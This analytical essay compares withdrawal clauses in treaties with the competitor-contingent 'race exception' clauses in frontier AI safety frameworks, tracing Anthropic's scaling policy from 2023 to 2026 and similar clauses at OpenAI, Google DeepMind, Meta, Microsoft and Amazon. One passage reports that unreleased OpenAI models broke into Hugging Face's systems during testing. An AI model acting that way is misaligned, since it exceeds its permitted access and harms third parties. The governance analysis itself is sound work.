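Single cases attract attention because they went wrong. Three large studies give a better idea of what is normal.

In "Exit, No Exit" (2010), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos and her coauthor Allison Nau examined 142 agreements drawn at random from the UN's treaty collection, on subjects including trade, the environment, human rights and security. Random sampling matters because famous treaties are a poor guide to ordinary ones. About 60% of the agreements had a withdrawal clause. This shows that such clauses are a normal part of serious agreements between states, and that including one is, on its own, little evidence of whether the states intend to keep their promises.

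In "Exiting Treaties" (2005), the international law professor Laurence Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. This is about one withdrawal for every three and a half treaties over six decades, although each treaty may have dozens of parties that could have left. Some states withdrew only to update their commitments, as when a state left an old labour convention to join its replacement. Helfer concluded that exit is infrequent but a regular part of treaty practice. He also argued that an easy exit can encourage more states to join and to accept deeper commitments, while making it easier to leave when those commitments become burdensome.

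Emilie Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Christopher Fariss studied derogation in "Emergency and Escape" (2011), using data they compiled on states of emergency and on formal derogations from the main human-rights treaties between 1976 and 2007. Stable democracies, and countries whose courts could restrain the government, were more likely than others to file derogations. The researchers argue that these governments have to answer to judges and voters at home, and use a formal notice to show them that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. Governments that nobody can hold to account have less reason to file one. A few countries, however, derogated so often that the exception became almost routine.

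This finding suggests that using an exception is not necessarily a sign of bad faith. A company that formally invokes an exception, explains why and sets an end date may be more trustworthy than one that never invokes an exception but has quietly stopped following its own policy.

This evidence covers only states that chose to join treaties whose terms they helped write, so a low rate of exit is hard to interpret. North Korea's is the only exit from the NPT, but India, Israel and Pakistan, which wanted to keep the option of nuclear weapons, never joined and so are not counted.

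A count of departures can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 states consider banning a weapon that only ten of them want. If the treaty has no exit clause, those ten stay out, and the other 90 join and never leave. The treaty has no departures, but it has changed no state's behaviour. If the treaty has an exit clause, five of the ten join, and three of those later leave. The record looks worse, with three departures among 95 members, but two states have given up a weapon they would otherwise have built.

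The same problem affects comparisons between clauses. Governments tend to demand an easy exit when they already expect trouble, so treaties with easy exits might lose more members even if the clauses had no effect. Kucik and Reinhardt tried to correct for this in their study of trade agreements, but a similar correction would be much less reliable for arms-control treaties, which are few and differ in many ways. A count of exits also misses cases where the threat of exit worked. For example, a government may have stayed within a limit because it knew that its rival could lawfully exceed the limit in three months.

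## Anthropic's competitor clauses, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy whenever its board agrees, and it published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. In the first version, rivals could affect Anthropic's promises only in an extreme emergency. By 2026, its strictest promises depended on how far ahead it was and how careful its rivals were.

### An exception for an extreme emergency

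In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities exceeded its safety measures. Anthropic's statement to the British government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy and stressed that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

The exception covered an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless it was stopped. AI also had to be useful for the defence. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

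This wording meets Walzer's two tests because it requires the danger to be both near and terrible. The word "global" matters because elsewhere in version 1.0 Anthropic used "catastrophe" for events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Walzer reserved his exemption for much worse dangers.

The clause meets Walzer's other conditions less well. He would require a leader to take any alternative with a reasonable chance of working, but Anthropic did not promise to look for one. It also set no minimum for how much its AI had to help, so a model that barely reduced the danger might have qualified. Anthropic had to consult a government but did not need its consent, so the company itself would decide whether there was an emergency. Nor did the clause say when the exception would end, and the bombing that Walzer condemned most strongly came after Britain's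 emergency had passed.

Even so, Anthropic could not easily have stretched this exception to cover ordinary competition. A rival's release of a powerful model with poor safeguards would not have triggered it unless a global catastrophe was close and Anthropic's AI could help prevent that catastrophe.

### The 2024 footnote

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, had a race exception instead. It applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk, so it "might decide to lower" the safeguards it required of itself. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

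The clause no longer required the rival to be a bad actor, the catastrophe to be imminent, or Anthropic's loosening to help stop it.

The clause was footnote 18, attached to the paragraph on how Anthropic changes its policy. Under that paragraph, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors and has no financial stake in the company. The footnote's position suggests that lowering a safeguard would have gone through the same steps. The footnote itself offered less protection. It required no particular evidence about the rival, set no minimum for the lowered safeguards and had no end date.

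The exception also weakened the strict pause rule in the main text of version 2.0. Under that rule, if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place at once, it would use quicker measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it would not train anything as capable until its security was ready. But the footnote let Anthropic lower the safeguard requirement, and weaker safeguards would then satisfy the pause rule.

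Anthropic also used two baselines for risk. It judged whether a model was dangerously helpful to weapon makers by comparing the model with what people could find online in 2023, so that rivals' progress could not make the danger look smaller. In the footnote, it compared its models with those of its rivals.

Anthropic's change log for version 2.0 lists eleven notable changes but not the switch from an emergency exception to a race exception, so few readers would have noticed it. In the same log, Anthropic describes the update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. The entries for versions 2.1 and 2.2, both from 2025, don't mention the footnote either.

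### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the unilateral promise to pause. *Version 3.4*, the most recent text, took effect on July 8, 2026, and gives the reasoning.

Anthropic argued that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused to improve its safeguards while others trained and released models without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. That could make the world less safe. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

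When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three more practical reasons.

- **Ambiguous evidence.** As Karnofsky also reported, the company could show neither that the weapons risk was low nor that it was high. By the time a long laboratory trial ended, more powerful models were available.
- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that its findings would prompt governments to act. The US government had instead turned towards competitiveness and growth.
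- **Safeguards that no company can build alone.** RAND, a research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights. It describes the highest, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic rejected the option of keeping its old structure and defining the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, because doing so would have defeated the policy's purpose.

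Unlike the other two, the last reason would apply even to a developer with no rivals. If a model needs a safeguard that nobody can build, an if-then commitment requires the developer to stop. Supporters of the old policy can reply that stopping in such a case was the policy's purpose. Anthropic answers that in 2023 it had expected governments to be helping by this stage, and they were not.

The argument against pausing alone is strongest for a developer level with its rivals that would have to pause for long. It is weaker for a leader, which can wait a while without losing its place, as Anthropic accepts elsewhere in the policy. The argument also assumes that other developers would carry on as before, so it leaves out the signal that Williams and Freund think a pause would send. Some safety research needs the newest models, but a three-month pause would set it back much less than a three-year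 one, and Anthropic does not distinguish between them.

Anthropic also overstated how rigid the old policy was. It wrote that the policy had limited absolute risk "without regard to" whether other developers did the same, but the 2024 footnote addressed the case in which they did not. Anthropic's public log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) records no use of the footnote. Rewriting the policy was easier than using the footnote because Anthropic did not have to name a rival or show that the rival's safeguards were weaker.

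### Company plans and industry-wide recommendations

Anthropic has replaced its single set of requirements with plans for itself and recommendations for the whole industry. It expects to carry out the plans regardless of what other companies do. It will argue for the recommendations but does not promise to follow them if other companies don't. Both cover four dangers: weapons like those that already exist, new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and AI that automates research.

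For the first danger, the recommendations and Anthropic's own promises are nearly the same. The recommendation is that developers should make a strong argument that their models will not make individuals or small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections or better ones, including filters that block dangerous answers, and expects to meet the recommendation continuously.

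The gap between Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans is much wider for automated research. Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to argue that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights, which would probably require the fourth of RAND's five levels of security. The developer should also be able to rule out serious misuse by its own staff, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development work and search the logs for problems, test its models' behaviour, and publish the results. It says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

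So Anthropic's unconditional promises are firmest for the most familiar dangers. They do set a minimum, which the 2024 footnote did not. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could have treated a careless rival as a reason to lower its protections against weapons misuse, but in version 3.4 it has promised to keep those protections at least as strong whatever its rivals do.

Many of the other plans are in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. The company will grade its own progress, and it says it will try not to weaken goals just because it failed to reach them.

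### Promises that depend on rivals

Appendix A of the policy contains Anthropic's competitor-contingent commitments, which cover three scenarios.

| Scenario | What has to be true | What Anthropic promises | When the duty to delay ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | When it has that argument, or no longer believes that its lead is significant |
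| Competitors are safe | There is strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does | When it has matched them, as far as it can tell |
| A competitor does something better | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | There is no firm duty to delay |

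In the first scenario, starting a delay requires more evidence than ending one. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence about all its competitors, but it can resume as soon as it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The length of the delay depends mostly on the size of the lead. Suppose that Anthropic is *L* months ahead, that it counts a lead as significant only if it is longer than *m* months, and that its safeguards need *T* months of work. If its rivals advance steadily while it waits, it will wait for *T* months or *L* − *m* months, whichever is shorter. If *L* is six, *m* is two and *T* is ten, it would stop waiting after four months, with 40% of the work done. If *L* were twelve instead, it would wait the full ten months and finish the safeguards.

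A developer following version 2.0 might have done much the same, pausing until a careless rival was about to catch up and then using the footnote. The two versions differ when Anthropic does not know how far along its rivals are. Version 3.4 lets it proceed in that case because it lacks clear evidence of a lead, whereas under version 2.0 it had to hold back because the footnote applied only if a rival was passing the threshold. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and says it will use its best judgment.

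In the second scenario, one careless competitor is enough to cancel the duty, but only if it is close to building a highly capable model. Anthropic could not cite a small developer that was years behind. Two careful companies could also both remain free to race if each wants strong evidence of the other's safety before it binds itself and neither publishes any. Anthropic hopes that developers will invest in demonstrating their safety, and that commitments like these will then prevent an accidental race to the bottom.

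None of the scenarios covers a close rival with weak safeguards, which is the case Anthropic used to justify the change. There, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that sentence in April, after readers asked whether the company could still pause when no scenario applied. It can, and Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it delayed training a model in November 2026. This freedom to pause is useful, but outsiders cannot require Anthropic to use it.

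### What counts as highly capable

The first two scenarios apply only to models that Anthropic concludes are "highly capable", which means that they cross its threshold for automated AI research. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at double its normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

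Anthropic has made the second route harder without changing the scenarios. In version 3.1, it compared the pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. In version 3.4, progress must also be double the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has seen without such help, and further acceleration must seem likely, not merely possible.

Suppose the fastest sustained pace in the past was 10 units a year, progress without AI's help would now have slowed to 5, and AI tools raise it to 10. This meets the comparison in version 3.1, because 10 is double 5. Version 3.4 requires 20, double the fastest past pace. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace would not show. That is a reasonable aim, but the change also narrowed the circumstances in which Anthropic must hold back.

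Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold anyway. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10, 2026, in which the company said its conclusion was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where Anthropic's research is heading.

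One condition in Appendix A is that Anthropic has a highly capable model or "will imminently develop" one. The November finding makes that condition much easier to meet. It does not by itself create a duty to delay, because both scenarios also require evidence about competitors.

### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

Anthropic can still defend a decision by pointing to its rivals, but it then owes more explanation. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explains why the benefits justify it. If it finds that the industry's AI systems pose a high absolute risk, and it justifies going ahead partly by its own small share, it must also cover

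- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors,
- how that comparison affected its assessment,
- what benefits come from keeping its models or advancing further, and
- what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

The last item continues the duty in the 2024 footnote, but Anthropic now has to report on its past efforts and does not promise to invest significantly in such efforts.

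Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, then tell the board and the Trust. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to move forward, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This is the strongest check in any version of the policy, because the Trust can refuse. In April 2026, version 3.2 also let the Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

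The check has gaps. Anthropic does not define a "major role" or name anyone to decide whether marginal risk has played one. The approval covers Risk Reports, which Anthropic does not issue for every release. The board could also abolish the Trust's veto over the Trust's objection, because changing the policy requires the board's approval but only consultation with the Trust.

### The six questions put to the three texts

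| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A reckless bad actor is likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI would help stop it | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic needs no exception; its duty to delay starts if it clearly leads or if all close rivals are safe |
| **Who decides** | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | Apparently the board, after consulting the Trust | Anthropic; the board and the Trust must also approve a Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role |
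| **Evidence** | A compelling case | None specified | "Clear" or "strong" evidence to start a delay, but only a belief to end one that depends on a lead |
| **How much it permits** | A substantial loosening | Lower safeguards, with no minimum | Going ahead without meeting the industry-wide recommendations, but with existing weapons protections kept |
| **Remaining duties** | Make the case publicly where possible | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation | Publish the absolute risk, the comparison with rivals, the benefits and the advocacy |
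| **End** | None stated | None stated | Nothing to end; the delay itself ends when the lead is gone or rivals are matched |

The 2023 text has by far the most demanding trigger, while the 2026 text has the most demanding disclosure duties. Anthropic replaced a commitment about its actions with one about what it would explain. This change is better than it sounds if employees, customers and legislators read the explanations and react to them. Otherwise, little is left to stop the company once its rivals are close.

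Version 2.0 is the weakest of the three on most counts because its trigger was loose and it had no standard of evidence, no minimum and no end. It looked strict because the promise to pause was in the main text and the exception was in a footnote.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in an interview with *Time* magazine in February 2026. He said that Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Kaplan had become the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, which made him one of the two people responsible for proposing changes to the policy.

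Karnofsky's defence relied less on the race than on the pressure he had felt under the old policy to find that models were not dangerous. The November finding gives his argument some support. The company announced, in a filing that investors would read, that it had met its most serious threshold. The finding alone did not oblige it to pause, and it might have been slower to reach the same conclusion if a pause had been required.

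Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. The earlier documents give this accusation considerable support. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund also describe the original policy as a commitment to pause, and they found the same elements in every version up to 2.2. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of that opening commitment could fairly feel misled, even if footnote 18 contained a warning.

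Anthropic's best reply is that it had always kept the right to revise the policy, which it called a living document. It also announced the change openly, at a time when it had the safeguards its existing models required. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing the company to build better filters against weapons misuse, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

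But the right to revise a promise does not settle whether the revision was fair to those who trusted it. Pausing would have hurt Anthropic more than any other part of the policy, and the company withdrew that commitment before having to act on it. The withdrawal may have made a difference within nine months. The 2024 and 2025 versions also had a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, although Anthropic measured it differently. If a model had crossed that threshold without the matching safeguards, Anthropic would have had to either pause or invoke the footnote and admit how great the overall risk was.

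Part of the disagreement is about which standard to hold Anthropic to. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation demands. Kaplan defends Anthropic by comparing it with its rivals, although the company originally promised to judge its safeguards against the danger.

Anthropic may say more about slowing down in a planned policy framework on the speed of AI development. The company promised the framework in its October roadmap, arguing that rules against releasing dangerous models may not be enough, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

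## Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

Within about six months of Anthropic's 2024 footnote, five other developers had published safety frameworks under which a rival's models could affect the developer's own safeguards. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, and OpenAI in April. Only OpenAI wrote a separate clause with a list of conditions. Google DeepMind used a single sentence. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon included the comparison with other models in how they decide whether a model is dangerous, where few readers would look for an exception.

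### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, did not compare its models with rivals' models. The second, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability needs such safeguards during development too, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them.

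The competitor clause covers both thresholds. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires of itself in that capability area. It may do so only if it

1. rigorously confirms that this has happened,
2. finds that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
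3. publicly acknowledges the change,
4. keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and
5. shares information to back up its claim that they are more protective.

OpenAI's clause applies only if another developer has already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic's 2024 footnote also applied if a rival was about to cross it. But OpenAI's clause also covers models that a rival has developed but not released, which outsiders would find very hard to examine. OpenAI does not define what it means to confirm something "rigorously", and nobody outside the company has to agree that it has done so.

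The argument depends mostly on the condition about overall risk. OpenAI reasons that a careless rival raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Williams and colleagues think this reasoning holds only if the risk does not grow with the number of people using unsafe models, and if people cannot do more harm by combining two models than by using either alone.

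Even when a dangerous model is already available to everyone, a developer with more users can add to the risk by dropping its own safeguards. Suppose 100 people a year would try to make a weapon if they had a capable model at hand, but only ten of them would go looking for an obscure one. Moss, a careless hypothetical company, has few users and releases a model that will help. Tarn's product is already on all 100 people's phones. If Tarn drops its safeguards because Moss has none, the number of people who get help rises from ten to 100. OpenAI doesn't say how large an increase in risk must be to count as "meaningful", or whether it would count several small changes together or judge each on its own.

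OpenAI must make the change public, which is valuable, but it does not have to name the rival or publish its estimate of the overall risk. It promises to share information only about whether its safeguards are still better than the rival's. Unlike Anthropic in 2024, it does not promise to press for regulation.

OpenAI says the requirement to stay more protective than a rival is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The requirement would stop two companies from undercutting each other, but if many companies adopted it, they could still all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company without it. Someone would also have to rank two companies' safeguards, which is difficult because a company might have better filters than its rival but worse protection against theft.

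The clause has no end date. If the rival improves its safeguards, OpenAI presumably has to improve its own to keep them stronger, but it never has to restore them to their original level.

### Who would decide

The clause does not specify who decides whether OpenAI has met the conditions. Ordinarily, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

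Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, describes a further limit. To get the approval of the attorneys general of California and Delaware for its October 2025 restructuring as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI agreed that the corporation's directors would consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee, which is now part of the nonprofit that controls the corporation, can also halt a release.

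Under that agreement, the directors should not use the clause to lower a safeguard just because a careless rival is taking customers. They could still argue that OpenAI has to keep up with its rivals to carry out its mission. OpenAI's 2018 Charter supports that argument by stating that the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AI affects society.

### A way around the conditions

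OpenAI may be able to take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. It estimates this risk by reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards.

In an ordinary review of an OpenAI model, the group might thus find weaker safeguards sufficient because a careless release by Moss had already created the danger. That part of the framework does not repeat the duties to announce an adjustment and to stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasons for major releases, but it may summarise or redact them. OpenAI may intend the group to apply the clause's limits whenever a rival's conduct lowers the standard, but the text would need one more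 sentence to require this.

### Has OpenAI replaced the clause?

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. During testing, unreleased OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capability.

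OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a broader approach that would combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and release. It does not mention competitors' safeguards, so it is unclear whether the new framework will keep the clause.

Two weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It was still using the existing framework. That September, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, although it had promised to review it at least once a year and had expected to make further changes before any model became Critical. The group thought OpenAI was improvising safeguards for Astra that it should have written down in advance.

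OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists posts from October 7 to November 9, 2026. They include an update to the Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, but no new Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 clause therefore seems to have still been OpenAI's published policy in early November.

OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has no competitor clause. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to meet its obligations under California law and the European Union's code of practice for AI. According to the group Not For Private Gain, California can penalise OpenAI for breaking this framework. But the group calls it a "watered-down version" of the older Preparedness Framework, partly because it does not require OpenAI to stop development when a model becomes Critical. OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework where its own practices go beyond the law.

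So OpenAI has attached its race exception to its stricter, voluntary promise but not to its weaker, legally binding one. A company has little need for an exception to a promise that is easier to keep, which makes counting exceptions a poor way to compare policies.

### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, by contrast, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the final stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. The details of the promise would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

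If OpenAI kept this promise, the race would have one competitor fewer, whereas the competitor clause only adjusts OpenAI's safeguards to the race. "Racing to the Precipice", a 2013 paper, models a race in which capability and risk-taking matter equally (*μ* = 1), enmity between teams is at its maximum, and no team knows its own or any other team's capability. Under those assumptions, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 75% if one of five teams drops out. It might fall further if that team also helped the leader with safety, which the model does not include.

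The Charter and the competitor clause do not contradict each other. The Charter requires OpenAI to give up its own project if the leading project is careful, while the competitor clause allows it to lower its safeguards if the leader is careless. But OpenAI itself judges whether the leader is careful, so it has a strong interest in finding fault with whoever is ahead.

OpenAI promised to help a project that came close to building AGI "before we do", so the pledge does not cover a careful rival that is level with OpenAI. The Charter also does not specify which project OpenAI should help if two careful rivals are both close.

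The pledge's current status is unclear. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman (2026), left it out of the five principles he set out for the company in *Our principles*, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". That could involve slowing down together, but it does not require OpenAI to stop competing with another developer.

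Still, OpenAI's website linked to the Charter in November 2026. Not For Private Gain says the restructuring agreements require the corporation to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. The group asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on that mission that it was still committed to the pledge, and to describe how it had prepared to carry it out. Keeping a promise to hand over the lead would take a lot of preparation, including agreements over staff, computing power and investors, and some way to judge the other project's safety.

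### Google DeepMind's three versions

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, did not compare its safeguards with competitors'. In the second, from February 2025, the company wrote that its own use of the protocols "may depend" on whether other developers took up similar ones, as Williams and colleagues point out.

Google DeepMind's sentence was broader than OpenAI's clause because it could apply when other developers had not adopted similar rules, even if no rival had released a dangerous model. The company did not say how many others had to adopt such rules or how similar the rules had to be. The sentence was close to the "only if" form of a race exception, but the words "may depend" made it looser, because the company did not promise to adopt the protocols even if everyone else did.

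Google DeepMind removed the sentence in September 2025. The new version has a narrower provision about security against theft of a model's weights. The company may adjust the level of security if its model has no capabilities "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security".

This makes more sense as a rule about theft than as one about misuse. A thief has little reason to steal a model if equally capable weights are free to download. Anyone can also test a public model, so Google DeepMind would not have to rely on rumours about what a rival has built. The argument is weaker if "publicly available" includes models that people can use only through a website. A thief cannot download the weights of such a model, and a second poorly guarded model gives thieves another target.

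The change is an unusual case of a developer narrowing a race exception. The earlier sentence had put the whole set of protocols in doubt. The provision that remains lets Google DeepMind lower one kind of safeguard, for a reason that outsiders can partly check.

### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta's February 2025 framework has no clause that lets the company lower a safeguard because of a rival. Such a clause is unnecessary because a rival's model can already prevent the safeguard from applying.

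Meta sets its thresholds by asking whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, such as a particular kind of attack. A model meets the most serious threshold, "critical", only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Suppose Meta builds the only model that can guide a novice through making a weapon. That model is critical. But if another developer had already released a model that could do the same, the attack could happen without Meta's model, so on a literal reading Meta's model would not be critical, even though it would be equally capable.

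The test gives an even stranger result if two companies build equally dangerous models at the same time. Each company can say that the attack could happen without its model, so neither model is critical. Courts have faced the same problem with fires. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither was necessary for the loss, and a strict test would excuse whoever started them. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the Minnesota Supreme Court avoided this by letting a jury hold a railway liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage.

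Meta could use a similar standard and ask whether its model would contribute substantially to an attack. It may already apply its test less literally than the wording suggests. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

They also note that Meta weighs a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release a model below the critical threshold. This could make Meta more willing to release a model with weaker safeguards. Other developers that compare themselves with Meta could then invoke their own exceptions and weaken their safeguards too.

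### When the baseline moves

Microsoft and Amazon also published frameworks in February 2025 that compare a model with what people can already use. Microsoft considers the "marginal capability uplift" a model provides over other tools and information, including "currently available open-weights models", which anyone can download. Amazon asks whether a model offers a material uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools". Williams and colleagues think this wording may include other companies' models.

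Measuring risk against a baseline of what is already available makes sense because dangerous information in a library book does not become more dangerous when a chatbot repeats it. Blocking it would annoy users without protecting anyone. The problem is that a baseline that includes the latest AI models rises with each release.

Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, and each new generation of models adds three percentage points. Developers apply strict safeguards to any model that adds at least five points.

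| Model generation | Novice's chance of success | Added since 2021 | Added since the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second | 7% | 6 points | 3 points |
| Third | 10% | 9 points | 3 points |
| Fourth | 13% | 12 points | 3 points |

A developer that measures from 2021 has to apply the safeguards from the second generation onwards, while one that measures from the best model already available never does, even though the novice's chance has risen thirteenfold. Nobody has invoked an exception, and no rival has behaved worse than the others.

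OpenAI's definitions keep rivals' latest models out of the baseline for judging risk. To judge whether a model gives novice weapon makers dangerous help, OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021. To decide whether a type of risk is new enough to track, it asks what people could do with existing tools "but without access to frontier AI". A rival can therefore change which safeguards OpenAI requires, but not whether OpenAI counts its own model as dangerous. This design is better because a company that wants to relax its safeguards has to admit that it is doing so for a dangerous model.

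A developer can also remove a danger from its framework entirely by changing a definition, without needing a competitor clause. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that it would handle the problem through other policies.

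### xAI, Nvidia and the Chinese developers

Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025. They found comparisons with competitors in "at least six", the five discussed here and Anthropic. The phrase "at least" leaves open whether any of the other seven (xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver, G42 and Shanghai AI Lab) has such a comparison somewhere in its definitions.

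Shanghai AI Lab was the only organisation from mainland China among the thirteen. Zhipu.ai was not on the list, although it had promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish a framework. A developer without a framework can still trigger other developers' race exceptions. If such a developer released a capable model with weak safeguards, OpenAI could consider using its clause, Google DeepMind could reconsider its security, and Meta's next model might no longer meet the company's "uniquely enable" standard.

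Williams and colleagues also found that only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for these comparisons. None of the six companies mentioned the fear of losing business, although safeguards take time and money. Mentioning it would have been embarrassing, but it would have helped readers judge how often a company might want to use its exception.

The answers to the six questions differ most between OpenAI and the other four companies. Williams and colleagues report no requirement that those four announce when a comparison with rivals has changed a decision.

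| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Meta, February 2025 | Microsoft and Amazon, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A rival has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Public models are about as capable and have weaker security | The threat scenario could occur without Meta's model | Existing tools, possibly including rivals' models, already give similar help |
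| **Who decides** | OpenAI; normally its leadership, with a board committee overseeing | Google DeepMind | Meta | Each company |
| **Evidence** | "Rigorous" confirmation, and a finding that overall risk would not meaningfully increase | A comparison of capabilities and security | A judgment about what could happen without the model | An assessment of how much help the model adds |
| **How much it permits** | Weaker safeguards in one capability area, but still stronger than the rival's | A lower level of security against theft | Treating the model as below the critical threshold | Treating the model as less dangerous |
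| **Remaining duties** | Announce the change and share information showing that its safeguards are stronger | None reported | None reported | None reported |
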